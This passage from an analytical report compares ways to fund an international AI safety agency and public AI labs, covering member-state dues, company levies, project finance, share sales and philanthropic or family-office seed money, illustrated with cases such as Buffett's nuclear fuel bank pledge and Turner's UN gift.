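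Juijn and colleagues think governments would waste money by compromising on a smaller frontier lab, because users flock to the best models and a lab that spent too little would produce inferior ones that hardly anyone used. This is a good argument against underfunding a lab that has to sell its models, but it does not apply to safety research, where a small team can produce a test that every developer uses. Governments could fund both the inspecting agency and the safety lab for less than €1 billion a year, while the Centre's frontier lab would spend that much in about five weeks.

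## How could governments, AI companies and investors pay?

Curl divides the income of international organisations into payments members owe, voluntary gifts, and money the organisation earns itself. He warns that donors greatly influence an organisation's mission, so the choice of funding also affects who controls the work. Supporters of a public lab have also suggested borrowing against future income and selling shares, as businesses do.

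| Source of money | Who gains control | How steady it is | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Member states, especially the largest payers | Steady if members pay on time | The agency, or a safety research lab |
| Earmarked contributions | The giver, within the chosen project | The giver can stop at any time | Extra projects at either body |
| Company fees or levies | The companies, if they can withhold the money; otherwise the governments that collect it | Rises and falls with the industry | The agency |
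| Project finance | Lenders, through the conditions of the loan | Reliable at first, but the lab must earn enough to repay it | A lab that sells services |
| Sale of shares | Holders of voting shares | A large sum at each sale and nothing in between | A commercial frontier lab |

### Why states pay too little for safety

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues compare AI safety to a stable climate or the eradication of a disease. Companies underfund such public goods, and governments can free-ride by benefiting from other countries' spending without contributing.

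Suppose the agency costs €375 million a year and prevents €100 million of damage a year in each of 20 countries. Together the countries avoid €2 billion of damage a year, and an equal split would cost each of them less than €19 million. But if one country refuses to pay, the other 19 can cover its share for about €1 million more each, and the country that refused still avoids its €100 million. Every government can reason this way, and if enough of them do, nobody pays for the agency.

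A state with enough at stake may pay anyway. In the same example, a country that expected to avoid €500 million of damage would gain even if it paid the full cost. Britain already funds its AI Security Institute alone, although other countries can use what the institute publishes. But a sole funder can also make decisions on its own. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might enforce standards that mainly serve their own interests, and that uncoordinated decisions could worsen the race between them.

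The agency is cheap enough for a few large states to fund in this way, but a frontier lab probably isn't. However, the lab can refuse to let non-payers use its models. This makes the models what economists call a club good, which many people can share but the owner can withhold. Free-riding is therefore a bigger problem for the agency, and for a safety lab that publishes its results, than for a lab that sells access.

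### Dues from member states

Members of an international body can agree to pay assessed contributions. A country accepts these dues as a legal obligation when it joins, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. The United Nations calculates each member's share from its national income, population and debt, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. For 2026, the United States owes 22% of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%.

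Curl would rather link dues to what each member gains. The International Maritime Organization charges states by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of trade. A joint AI research body could base dues on how many of its researchers come from each country. If CERN did this, Italy would pay more than Germany, because Italians make up 16.1% of its personnel and Germans 9.3%. To stop members from manipulating such a formula, Curl would cap each country's dues and have the body hire on merit. He also suggests separating votes from payments, as CERN does, so that poorer countries keep their influence.

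The closest equivalent to fleet tonnage for a safety agency would be the AI compute in each country. Europe hosts about 5% of the world's total, so European countries would together owe about €19 million a year. Countries with many large data centres would pay for the inspections those sites required. But a government could reduce its bill by under-reporting its chips, and inspectors need an accurate count. Charging in broad bands would weaken that incentive, because a few thousand chips would rarely change the bill.

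Whatever the formula, members may not pay, because a national parliament can decline to provide money that the country legally owes to an international body. The United States owed the UN $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, including $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026). Part of the peacekeeping debt grows automatically, because the UN charges the United States 26.15% of those costs and Congress has capped the American share at 25% since 1994.

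American payments have also become harder to predict. The Trump administration paid the UN nothing in 2025 and left the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNESCO, according to Arab News' *US pays about $160m of the nearly $4 billion it owes* (2026). In September 2026 it paid $725 million towards the regular budget. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) reports that the United States is withdrawing from more than 30 UN bodies.

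The UN began 2026 without cash reserves, and in January Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse". Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026) reports that a wider shortage of money, including cuts in voluntary aid, has forced the UN system to reduce peacekeeping, humanitarian programmes and the monitoring of food supplies. The main weakness is the UN's dependence on a few large payers. Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that 141 states, most of the membership, had paid their regular dues in full by the end of September, and that one state owed more than 90% of the unpaid amount.

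An AI agency would be similarly vulnerable if a major funder withdrew. If the United States paid 22% of a €375 million budget, its withdrawal would cost the agency about €82 million a year, more than the cost of all 150 of its model testers. Dues based on compute would make the agency depend even more on the United States, which is another reason to cap any one country's share.

International bodies can penalize members for not paying, but this works best when the members need something from the body. The UN suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) stops technical assistance to members in arrears. Curl suggests an AI body could withhold its reports, computing resources or model evaluations. Withholding evaluations would be a poor choice for a safety agency, because the non-paying country's models would go untested.

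International bodies also need to be flexible with members that cannot pay. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN dues and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the dues, and Greece kept its institutes and its membership. An AI body would need reserves to do the same.

Dues would suit both the agency and a safety research lab, since their budgets could be roughly stable. They would be a poor fit for a frontier lab, because its costs could rise quickly and few parliaments would agree in advance to cover the increases. Germany's share of the European lab that Juijn and colleagues designed, for example, would be about €2.1 billion a year. If frontier costs grew 3.5-fold in a year, Germany would owe more than €7 billion the next year.

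### Gifts with conditions

Governments often prefer voluntary contributions because they can choose the project and stop paying at any time. These contributions supply over 75% of the WHO's annual budget and supplied 95% of the International Organization for Migration's in 2024. Curl reports that some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. This claim about motives is hard to prove, but an AI agency would face the same temptation to protect its funding whenever it had to criticise an American or Chinese developer.

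Under Curl's rule, an AI body should be able to carry out its core functions even if all voluntary contributions stopped. The safety agency should therefore pay for testing, inspections and incident investigations with dues or levies. Gifts could pay for one-off reports or for training testers in poorer countries.

Earmarked gifts create extra work because staff have to seek out donors and report on each project separately. They also let a donor bypass the body's decision-making, for example by forbidding it to spend the money in countries under the donor's sanctions. Curl recommends three rules that Kristina Daugirdas has proposed: require several donors for each project, limit any one donor's share, and decide in advance which restrictions are acceptable. Under the third rule, an AI agency might accept money for testing models' hacking skills but refuse money for testing only Chinese models.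 Limiting each donor's share would also reduce the harm when a donor left.

Donors can give computing time as well as cash, and EFAI's private partners have promised to do so. Donated computing time can make the lab more dependent on a donor than cash would, because the lab would need time to move its work elsewhere if the donor withdrew its computers.

### Fees from AI companies

Some international bodies earn part of their income. The International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on standards its members sold, and the ITU raised 20.9% of its 2024 budget from activities such as publications and radio filings. Curl suggests that an AI body could charge for compulsory audits, and estimates that about 45 companies paying about $200,000 each would bring in roughly $10 million a year.

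That would cover less than 3% of the agency's budget. To pay for all of it, each of the 45 companies would have to contribute more than €8 million. A flat fee would also be much harder on a new company than on Google. If developers could choose their auditor, the agency might become lenient to attract customers. Developers should therefore have to use the agency and pay the same fee whether they pass or fail.

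Hassabis wants companies to pay for much more than audits. He writes that funding for the American standards body he proposes "would need to be substantial and likely mostly come from industry", so that it could attract excellent staff and test models on a large scale. He bases the idea on FINRA, which is funded by its members' fees (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

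The case for company funding is strong because frontier developers create the risks and earn the profits, while taxpayers in countries without an AI industry have little reason to pay for testing. Companies can also provide money faster than governments can ratify a treaty. The danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

### Could companies capture the body they pay for?

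A company that funds the agency voluntarily can threaten to stop paying if testers find a serious fault in its new model shortly before release. If the company provides half of the agency's budget, managers must weigh warning about the fault against their colleagues' jobs. A legal duty to pay removes that threat. For example, American stockbrokers that deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, so they can't escape its fees by leaving. Hassabis does not say whether payments would be compulsory during his plan's voluntary phase, when the body would be most vulnerable.

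Companies could also gain influence by supplying engineers and computers. SiliconANGLE reported that Hassabis wants the private sector to provide most of the infrastructure and technical talent, but his own text says that industry money should pay for them. A body with its own budget could choose whom to hire and rent computers from a supplier that had no models for it to test. If it borrowed engineers from the labs, some would be judging their past and future employers.

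Companies could also capture the body by influencing its choice of tests. Hassabis expects it to develop its first evaluations in consultation with the labs, so companies would help write the tests they had to take until the body could write its own private ones. The board could also become biased if AI companies had seats on it beside the independent experts, as Fortune (2026) assumed they would. Companies could supply useful knowledge without holding enough seats to control appointments, budgets or test results.

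Large companies might even welcome strict rules. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have lawyers and security teams, while a smaller rival would have to hire them. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most new companies until they build a model good enough to compete.

Amodei prefers a government agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block model releases from the day it opens. Industry could still help fund it, since the FAA gets most of its funding from federal taxes on air tickets, freight and fuel. A tax may best protect the agency from financial pressure, because companies pay the government and the agency never has to ask them for money. The legislature could still cut the agency's budget, perhaps after lobbying by the same companies, so the law should also fix the agency's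 share of the tax revenue for several years.

### What would a levy of 0.1% raise?

A small levy on AI revenue would raise far more than audit fees. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its annualised revenue at $81 billion in a filing. *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) puts OpenAI's at close to $50 billion. Both figures are unaudited. A 0.1% levy would raise $81 million a year from Anthropic and about $50 million from OpenAI, or about $131 million in total.

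That is about a third of the agency's €375 million budget, treating a dollar as equal to a euro. The two companies could pay for all of it with just under 0.3% of their revenue. To pay for Juijn and colleagues' frontier lab, they would have to give about 8% of their revenue to a competitor.

A government would be unwise to base the charge on annualised revenue, which *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) defines as recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. In late September, unnamed sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, which would have added $20 million to its charge. The two companies' actual third-quarter revenue was about $27 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). A 0.1% charge on four times that amount would be $108 million instead of $131 million,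 partly because sales were still growing. Audited revenue from the previous year would be a safer basis, though the agency's income would lag behind a fast-growing industry.

The companies also count sales differently, so the law would need one definition of revenue for all of them. Anthropic includes all of its sales through cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, Anthropic might report $100 and OpenAI $80, and Anthropic would owe 25% more on the same sale. AI revenue is harder to define for Google and Meta, because they use AI inside their search and advertising businesses.

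Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering* reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. A levy on profits would therefore collect nothing from it. A 0.1% levy on revenue would have collected $10 million that quarter, about a thousandth of the loss and too little to decide whether the company survives.

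In this example Anthropic would pay 62% of the levy, so the agency would lose most of that income if Anthropic failed or moved its sales outside the law's reach. Combining the levy with dues from member states would reduce the risk. If the levy raised €131 million, member states would have to pay the other €244 million. Losing an American contribution of 22% of the dues would then cost the agency about €54 million, compared with €82 million if dues funded the whole budget.

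No international body can tax AI companies directly, so governments would have to collect the money. The United States could tax its own developers' worldwide revenue. If it declined, other countries could still tax sales to their own customers, but they would raise less and might face American retaliation.

### Borrowing against the lab's future income

The coalition that Guerreschi founded planned to start its public lab with at least $15 billion, mostly from project finance. In project finance, a separate company runs a single project, and lenders rely mainly on that project's income for repayment. Before building a power station, for example, developers might sign a 20-year contract to sell its electricity, and banks would lend against that contract.

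The coalition's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* plan uses two kinds of contract to create similar confidence. In a pre-licensing agreement, a state or company would commit to paying for technology the lab had yet to develop. In pre-commercial procurement, governments would pay to develop something not yet on sale. Sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and private investors would then provide the capital. AI companies that contributed staff and inventions would receive a share of the revenue.

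When it published the plan in 2024, the coalition was seeking early investments of $50,000 to $300,000 and preliminary commitments of up to $2 billion. The full $2 billion would cover only about 13% of the initial cost.

AI chips make this kind of borrowing expensive because their useful life is only about five years. If lenders provided the full $15 billion at 8% interest, repaid in equal yearly payments, a 20-year loan like one for a power station would require the lab to pay about $1.5 billion a year. If lenders wanted their money back within five years, the lab would pay about $3.8 billion a year. Seven founding states that guaranteed the five-year loan equally would each be responsible for about $540 million a year, not including the lab's spending on salaries and electricity.

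If the lab's costs grew as fast as the coalition assumed, its first lenders would also depend on new investors to provide at least $75 billion in the second year, because without that money the lab could fall behind and might not earn enough to repay them. Lenders to a power station do not normally depend on others making much larger investments every year.

### What if the lab fell behind or withheld a model?

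The plan lists four sources of income. Some would be more reliable than others if the lab's models became uncompetitive or the lab decided its best model was too dangerous to release.

| Income | If the lab fell behind | If it withheld a model |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for technology and back-end services | Customers would leave unless their contracts prevented it | Older models could still earn something |
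| Direct services | Sales would shrink | Sales would continue with older models |
| Rent from its infrastructure | Would continue, at lower prices as the chips aged | Would continue, possibly from less cautious developers |
| Compliance certificates | Would continue if the law required them | Would continue, but with a conflict of interest |

Lenders would therefore care most about the terms of the advance contracts. If states had to pay no matter what the lab produced, lenders would be fairly safe, but taxpayers would carry the risk and the loan would effectively be public debt. If states had to pay only for a competitive model, lenders would carry the risk and charge higher interest. Pension funds, which owe their members a reasonable return, might refuse to lend.

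The second kind of contract would also give the lab a financial reason to release a dangerous model. If the lab delayed a release by six months, it would have to cover about $1.9 billion of debt payments from other income. Anthropic and OpenAI both delayed the wide release of new models in 2026 under government pressure.

Non-voting shares would stop investors from outvoting member states, but lenders could still set conditions on their loans, and shareholders could refuse to buy more shares when the lab next needed money. Lenders to a project usually have a claim on its assets if it defaults. They could reasonably take the lab's buildings and chips, but the loan agreement would have to exclude the model weights.

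Governments could reduce the pressure by guaranteeing the debt payments during a safety delay. The lab might then cite safety when a model was late for other reasons, so an outside agency should decide whether the delay was justified. Public guarantees would make project finance much safer for the world, but they would remove most of its appeal to governments that hoped to avoid paying.

Lenders also have reason to be cautious because OpenAI, which has one of the best-known products in the world, spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. A new public lab would start without OpenAI's customers. Project finance might work for a data centre that rented computing power to universities and companies under long contracts, because its income would not depend on having the best model.

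### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership without creating a public lab. One or more companies would build AGI under government rules, and investors from all over the world, including rival governments, would buy their shares. He says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction and offers it mainly for comparison with other models.

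A company could separate profits from control by issuing several classes of share. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares ten and class C shares 1,000. If a company issued 900 class A shares, 90 class B and ten class C, and every share earned the same profit, the class C owners would receive 1% of the profits and have about 85% of the votes. Anyone could buy class A shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accepted an agreement on responsible AI. A limit of perhaps 20% for any one country would keep ownership spread out. This model would let private investors vote, unlike Forethought's project, which would give companies shares but no votes.

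Bostrom argues that his model could start much sooner than a treaty organisation because it relies on company law and property rights, which already exist and are well tested. It would also need no large public budget. Powerful people in many countries would own part of the company and would oppose any attempt by the American government to seize it. Rivals of the United States that shared in the profits might also feel less need to race, though Bostrom accepts that this would not be enough to make them give up their own projects.

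Bostrom also argues that his model would be fairer than an American government project. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts a project owned equally by all Americans at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. This is a weak argument against a public lab, because a global lab owned equally by everyone would score 0 by the same method. His better argument is that governments may never agree to build such a lab.

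In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion, while OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027. Business Today put Anthropic's share sale at $90 billion and described it as heavily oversubscribed. That is six times what the coalition wanted for its whole lab, so investors will provide very large sums to an AI company they expect to grow.

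One objection is that foreign investors could not rely on their rights. China restricts foreign investment, and even an American government that had promised not to nationalise an AI company might do so if AGI became vital to national security. The government could also stop the company from selling its best models abroad, leaving foreign shareholders with profits but no access to those models. Bostrom replies that these problems make his model harder to achieve but no less desirable, and that the strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust American promises.

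Critics also complain that the model would reward the founders and early investors who helped create the danger. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to punish people retroactively for responding to existing incentives, but he would accept higher taxes on their gains, short of rates near 100%. His reply addresses past conduct better than future incentives, because the prospect of huge profits would still encourage companies to hurry.

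The most serious safety objection is that wider ownership would not change what the company builds. Many small shareholders could want faster growth as much as a few large ones, and the money from a share sale would pay for more data centres. Bostrom leaves safety mostly to government regulation, so his model would still need an agency and a separate way to pay for it, such as a tax on AI companies' profits or revenue.

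Wealthier people would also own more shares. Bostrom suggests that sovereign wealth funds and charities could buy shares on behalf of people too poor to invest. A 1% stake in Anthropic would cost $14 billion at its target valuation, almost as much as the coalition sought to start a lab.

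## Why ask philanthropists and family offices to pay first?

Investors will pay for AI that can earn a return, but a safety agency would have little to sell, and governments tend to underpay for work that also benefits other countries. Some people therefore want private donors to fund an international institution's first years and governments to take over later. *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024) makes the most detailed case for this. David Evan Harris teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and used to manage research at Meta. Anamitra Deb is a managing director of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, so he works for the kind of donor the paper is meant to persuade.

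### An interim institution

Harris and Deb want one or more philanthropists to give "tens of millions of dollars" to run an Interim International AI Institution for three years. Between 50 and 60 experts in technology, law, policy and social science would work full-time in one place. The institution would resemble a safety agency more than a public lab, but it would have no power to inspect or license anyone.

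Its first job would be to help any government or parliament that was writing AI rules. Staff would offer legal and technical advice, translation, and help with communications and legislative strategy, and would encourage countries to choose compatible rules. They would also prepare tools for future regulators, including a trial global licensing and registration scheme, software for detecting unlicensed AI systems and AI-driven influence campaigns, and guidelines for developers on testing models and disclosing training data. A country that later made licensing compulsory could then adopt a scheme that had already been tested.

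The institution would also bring together the many bodies that now write AI standards separately. For example, staff might try to reconcile China's approach to watermarking with that of an industry coalition led by Adobe. Watermarking adds a signature to AI-generated content that is hard to remove. Staff would also coordinate research on public problems such as climate change and disease, teach free online courses, and build a global version of the National AI Research Resource, an American program that gives researchers access to computing power.

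The budget is realistic for advice but not for computing. Employing sixty experts for three years would cost about €38 million at CERN's average pay, or €90 million at a frontier lab's. Computing over the same period would cost about €105 million, even on the modest scale estimated for the safety agency. Harris and Deb would also require AI companies to reserve some of their capacity for researchers, but a private institution could not impose that requirement without a government's help.

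Harris and Deb say much less about who would be in charge. They call the institution "interim" because they accept that it would need a democratic mandate in the long run. They want checks on the funders' power and suggest that civil society groups advise the donors. But they do not say who would appoint the director, or what would happen if a donor objected to advice that staff gave a government.

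After three years, or sooner if possible, the United Nations could take ownership of the institution and its assets. Staff would record what had worked and what had failed, and recommend a design for the successor. The UN's leaders would have to agree to the transfer, and the fourth year would need funding. In 2024 Harris and Deb expected a UN AI office to exist by the end of 2025. But the UN is so short of money that it might struggle to keep 60 well-paid experts even if it wanted to.

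### Do the arguments for private money hold up?

Harris and Deb argue that philanthropists and family offices should pay first because governments act too slowly, AI's harms cross borders, foundations have money they can put at risk, and a working prototype would help states reach agreement.

The claim about speed holds for negotiations between many governments, but a single government can act quickly. Britain announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into a national AI safety institute that November. Private money therefore saves the most time where several countries would otherwise have to agree on a budget. Three years of funding may still be too short. If a donor had paid for the interim institution as soon as Harris and Deb published their plan, the money would run out in September 2027, probably before any international agency existed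 to take over its work.

Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, also argues that philanthropy can build safeguards sooner than governments. The Next Web reports that he sees donors as funding public goods until regulators are ready, and that he pointed to the American and British institutes' difficulty keeping staff. Donors can pay higher salaries than government departments, but this could worsen the problem if their institutions hired the regulators' best people.

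AI's harms cross borders, especially when developers release open models. Harris and Deb cite a study that found at least 34 online tools for turning photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, and a ban in one country does not stop developers elsewhere from offering them. But some of their examples show that a large market can influence companies by itself. Sam Altman threatened to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe over the EU's AI Act, then backed down when a European commissioner challenged him. Mistral lobbied for a broad exemption for open models, did not get it, and a few months later announced a closed model with Microsoft. Cross-border harms are a reason to want an international body, whoever pays for it.

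Foundations can take risks because they don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders, but they have not always spent much on AI governance. By Harris and Deb's rough count, American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023. About a third of that, or $17 million a year, went to governance and policy. An institution that cost $50 million over three years would need about the same amount again each year, so it is an exaggeration to say that existing donors could "easily" fund it, although the count is incomplete and actual giving may have been higher.

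Rich people also give more slowly than the argument assumes. According to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, even the wealthy tend to give away only about 1–1.5% a year. One reason is the donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives donors the full tax benefit immediately but lets them delay distributing the money for as long as they like. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the results of the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to donate most of their wealth, underwhelming, partly because newly rich people get conflicting advice from lawyers, financial advisers and colleagues. Donors may take years to decide, though their money can move quickly once they do.

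The evidence on prototypes is mixed. Philanthropists helped pay for the UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI. Harris and Deb say the body could begin work without waiting for contributions from member states. It later recommended the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue that the UN now has. Private money probably helped, but the body already had a mandate from the secretary-general, which the interim institution would lack.

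Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a better example of states taking over the cost of something donors started. The Gates Foundation pledged $750 million over five years to help launch it in 2000, and governments later became its main funders. But governments could see children getting vaccines in return for their money. An AI agency would ask some of them to accept inspections and limits, and they might refuse even if the prototype worked perfectly. Even Harris and Deb say most countries don't want to be the first to restrain themselves. A prototype would make it cheaper and easier to write rules, but it would do little to change that incentive. The prototype is therefore more likely to lead to permanent funding if it mainly offers help, such as training testers in poorer countries.

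### How a family office differs from a foundation

A family office is a private organisation that manages the wealth of one or more families. Its staff choose investments, handle taxes and trusts, and often organise the family's giving. A foundation, by contrast, holds money that must be used for charity and that the donor cannot take back. Many families have both, and the office may manage the foundation's investments.

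The table shows the main differences under American rules, but other countries have different rules. British charities, for example, don't have to spend a fixed amount each year, and may campaign for new laws that would further their charitable purposes.

| | Private foundation | Family office that serves one family |
|---|---|---|
| Whom its managers must serve | The foundation's charitable purposes | The family, including the beneficiaries of its trusts |
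| What it must give away | About 5% of its investment assets a year | Nothing |
| What the public can see | A yearly tax return that lists its grants | Usually very little |
| Paying to influence legislation | Largely forbidden | Allowed, within lobbying and campaign-finance rules |
| Combining grants and investments | Allowed if the investments are mainly charitable and profit is not a significant aim | Any combination the family wants |
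| Tax | The donor gets a deduction when the money goes in | No deduction unless the money goes to a charity |

The lobbying rule matters for an institution that would advise governments on legislative strategy. An American foundation can pay for neutral research, and for technical advice that a legislature has requested in writing, but not for a campaign to pass a particular bill. Under American tax rules, a treaty that needs the Senate's consent also counts as legislation once the president's representatives begin negotiating it. At that stage, a family could still use its own taxable money to campaign for an AI treaty, but its foundation could not.

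A family office can also combine different kinds of finance more easily than a foundation can. It might give an agency $4 million to develop safety tests and lend it another $6 million for a secure building, to be repaid when member states paid their dues. A foundation could do something similar, but its lawyers would have to show that the loan was charitable. It would also have to supervise how the agency spent the money if the agency was not a recognised charity.

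Managers of a family trust must look after its beneficiaries, who may include grandchildren and people not yet born, and they generally can't give trust money away unless the trust's terms allow it. So the easiest money to use is what living family members own outright.

### The case for using family offices

Sergio Alonso Fernández de Córdova y de Veyga (2025), who chairs the PVBLIC Foundation, argues in *As America pulls back, global families step in* that rich families can start projects that governments cannot or will not. He writes that these families "move faster than governments, stay longer than politicians", and that they can bring together people who would not normally cooperate and fund pilots that governments later expand. He cites a Deloitte estimate that more than 8,000 family offices manage $3.1 trillion.

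His article is about development, clean energy and the environment, and he does not discuss a public AI lab or a safety agency. It is a commentary, and his foundation works with hundreds of family offices. He gives no figures on how often their pilots grew into public programmes. He also admits that some families care mainly about appearances or know too little to contribute much.

The argument for speed applies fairly well to AI. One person or a small committee can often approve a payment from a family office, whereas a foundation may need its board's approval and an international body may need the votes of dozens of governments. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, a family could have hired specialists within weeks to draft a common format for incident reports, which governments could have used in their autumn negotiations.

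These funders' patience is harder to rely on. The Next Web's *Beyond Venture Capital* notes that family offices, unlike venture capital funds, aren't bound by ten-year fund cycles. They can therefore wait longer for a profit, but they may not be willing to fund an agency that never makes one. A family can also lose interest, quarrel, or pass control to children with other priorities. A foundation may change its priorities too, but it must still spend its money on charitable work.

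Private gifts would be most useful for work with no commercial return. A very rich family may still have a selfish reason to contribute. If a family with $2.7 billion believed that an agency would reduce its chance of losing half its fortune by 0.1 percentage points, that protection would be worth about $1.35 million to it. But the family would get the same protection if somebody else paid, so it would be tempted to free-ride, as governments are.

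Harris and Deb write about charitable foundations and philanthropists, and Berger writes about philanthropy. Fernández de Córdova y de Veyga writes about family offices, but not about AI. The case for asking family offices to start an AI agency combines their arguments. Nobody appears to have published a direct appeal to family offices to fund either an agency or a public lab.

The closest examples are appeals to donors or investors in general. The 2024 plan for the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* invited donors and early investors to take part, but did not mention family offices. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has held events for finance professionals and technology workers. It invites people who want to give more than $100,000 to work on reducing AI risk, but does not ask them to found an international body.

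The lab's backers needed very little money at first. *Funding*, by the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, asked for $80,000 for essential work in 2024, including preparations for the coalition's Geneva summit, and $1.5 million over three years. In late 2026, the coalition was spending about $7,500 a month and looking for $30,000 for the next 90 days, along with about $800,000 from institutional funders for the next 18 months. Many family offices could easily afford the $800,000. The coalition's difficulty in raising even the $30,000 suggests that donors doubt its plan or have never heard of it.

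### What family offices do with AI now

Family offices mostly treat AI as an investment. In a survey by UBS (2026), 65% had already invested in AI businesses, from chip makers and data centres to software companies. Cheesley (2026) reports that the bank surveyed 307 offices between January and March, and that their average net worth was $2.7 billion. These families are unusually rich, since Deloitte's estimate works out at less than $400 million per office on average.

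Family offices also buy stakes in companies directly. CNBC, citing the data company Fintrx, reported that they made 41 direct investments in February 2026, nearly all connected to AI. One of the investors was Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's firm, which does both philanthropy and investing. It joined a $1 billion funding round for the AI developer World Labs.

FINTRX's *Family Office Deal Activity Slows Despite Surge in AI Investments* reported that direct investments by family offices fell by 32% in the first half of 2025, while those in AI rose. S&P Global (2026) counted 158 direct investments across all sectors in all of 2025, worth $12.9 billion in total, more than double the previous year's value. The average investment was about $82 million, enough to run Harris and Deb's institution for three years on most assumptions about pay. The two companies count deals differently, so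 their figures can't be read as a single trend.

Some offices also use AI in their own work. Citi found in 2025 that 22% had automated operational tasks or used AI to analyse investments, up from 13% in 2024. It also found that 57% saw a lack of internal expertise as the biggest barrier to adopting AI. Morgan Lewis' *AI and the Family Office* (2026) describes a seminar the law firm held for family offices on investing in AI businesses and using AI internally.

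These figures do not measure giving, so some of these families may be funding AI safety work privately. But the figures show two practical problems. An office without enough expertise to choose AI software would probably need outside help to judge a plan for inspecting data centres. And a family that owned shares in a chip maker might lose money if the agency it funded recommended limits on chip sales.

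The sums also look less trivial compared with what families normally give. At the rates Asterisk reports, a family with $2.7 billion would give about $27–40 million a year to all its causes. Paying $10 million a year for an interim AI institution would take at least a quarter of that. Ten such families could each pay $1 million a year instead, but they would have to agree with one another and would lose some of the speed that made them attractive as funders.

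### Warren Buffett and the nuclear fuel bank

In September 2006 the investor Warren Buffett pledged $50 million towards a reserve of reactor fuel under the IAEA's control. Countries that lost their normal supply for political reasons could buy fuel from it, so they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs. Buffett made the pledge through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity he advised. It depended on the IAEA approving the reserve and on one or more governments contributing another $100 million, or uranium of the same value, within two years.

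The governments took two and a half years to meet the financial condition. The United States promised nearly $50 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kuwait's pledge brought the total to the required amount in March 2009, after the charity had extended the deadline.

Approval took longer, because some developing countries feared that the bank would become an excuse to deny them enrichment technology. The plan therefore had to make clear that countries could use the bank without giving up their right to enrich uranium. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved it in December 2010, by 28 votes to none with six abstentions. The agency signed an agreement with Kazakhstan, the host country, in 2015 and opened the building in 2017. The fuel arrived in late 2019, 13 years after Buffett's pledge.

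The bank now holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough for the core of one large reactor. No country is known to have bought any. The bank may still be useful as insurance, but there is no clear evidence that it has persuaded any country not to build an enrichment plant.

Buffett's money helped attract twice as much from governments, and his deadline gave supporters a specific target. At the same ratio, donors who wanted to start a €375 million safety agency would offer €125 million for its first year, and governments would have to contribute €250 million. The conditions also protected Buffett from paying for a project that governments did not want.

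Buffett promised money first but, unlike the donors in Harris and Deb's proposal, did not pay for a working institution before governments joined. The bank still took 13 years, even though the IAEA already existed and had inspectors, a board and a legal right to hold the fuel. A donor who set similar conditions for AI would have no equivalent agency to give the money to. Without conditions, a donor could start much sooner but might end up paying for the institution indefinitely.

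### Ted Turner and the United Nations

In September 1997 Ted Turner, the American founder of CNN, promised the United Nations $1 billion. The United States was then withholding more than $1 billion in dues, partly to protest what it considered the UN's inefficiency. Turner at first hoped to pay off the American debt himself, but the UN could not accept a private citizen's money as a member state's dues. He instead created the United Nations Foundation to pay for UN projects and raise money from others.

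To keep control of how it used the gift, the UN set up its own office, the United Nations Fund for International Partnerships, to handle the foundation's money. The deputy secretary-general chaired the office's advisory board. Harris and Deb see this as a possible model for connecting their institution to the UN. They also credit the foundation with inspiring or channelling hundreds of millions of dollars in further donations from individuals, companies and governments.

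Turner had planned to pay $100 million a year for ten years, mostly in shares of Time Warner, the company that had bought his business. The shares lost much of their value after Time Warner merged with AOL, and he took well over ten years to finish paying. An agency that depended on one donor's shares for its salaries might have to dismiss inspectors when the stock market fell. Donors whose wealth consists of AI companies' shares would create the same risk, and those shares could crash just when a struggling developer was tempted to cut its spending on safety.

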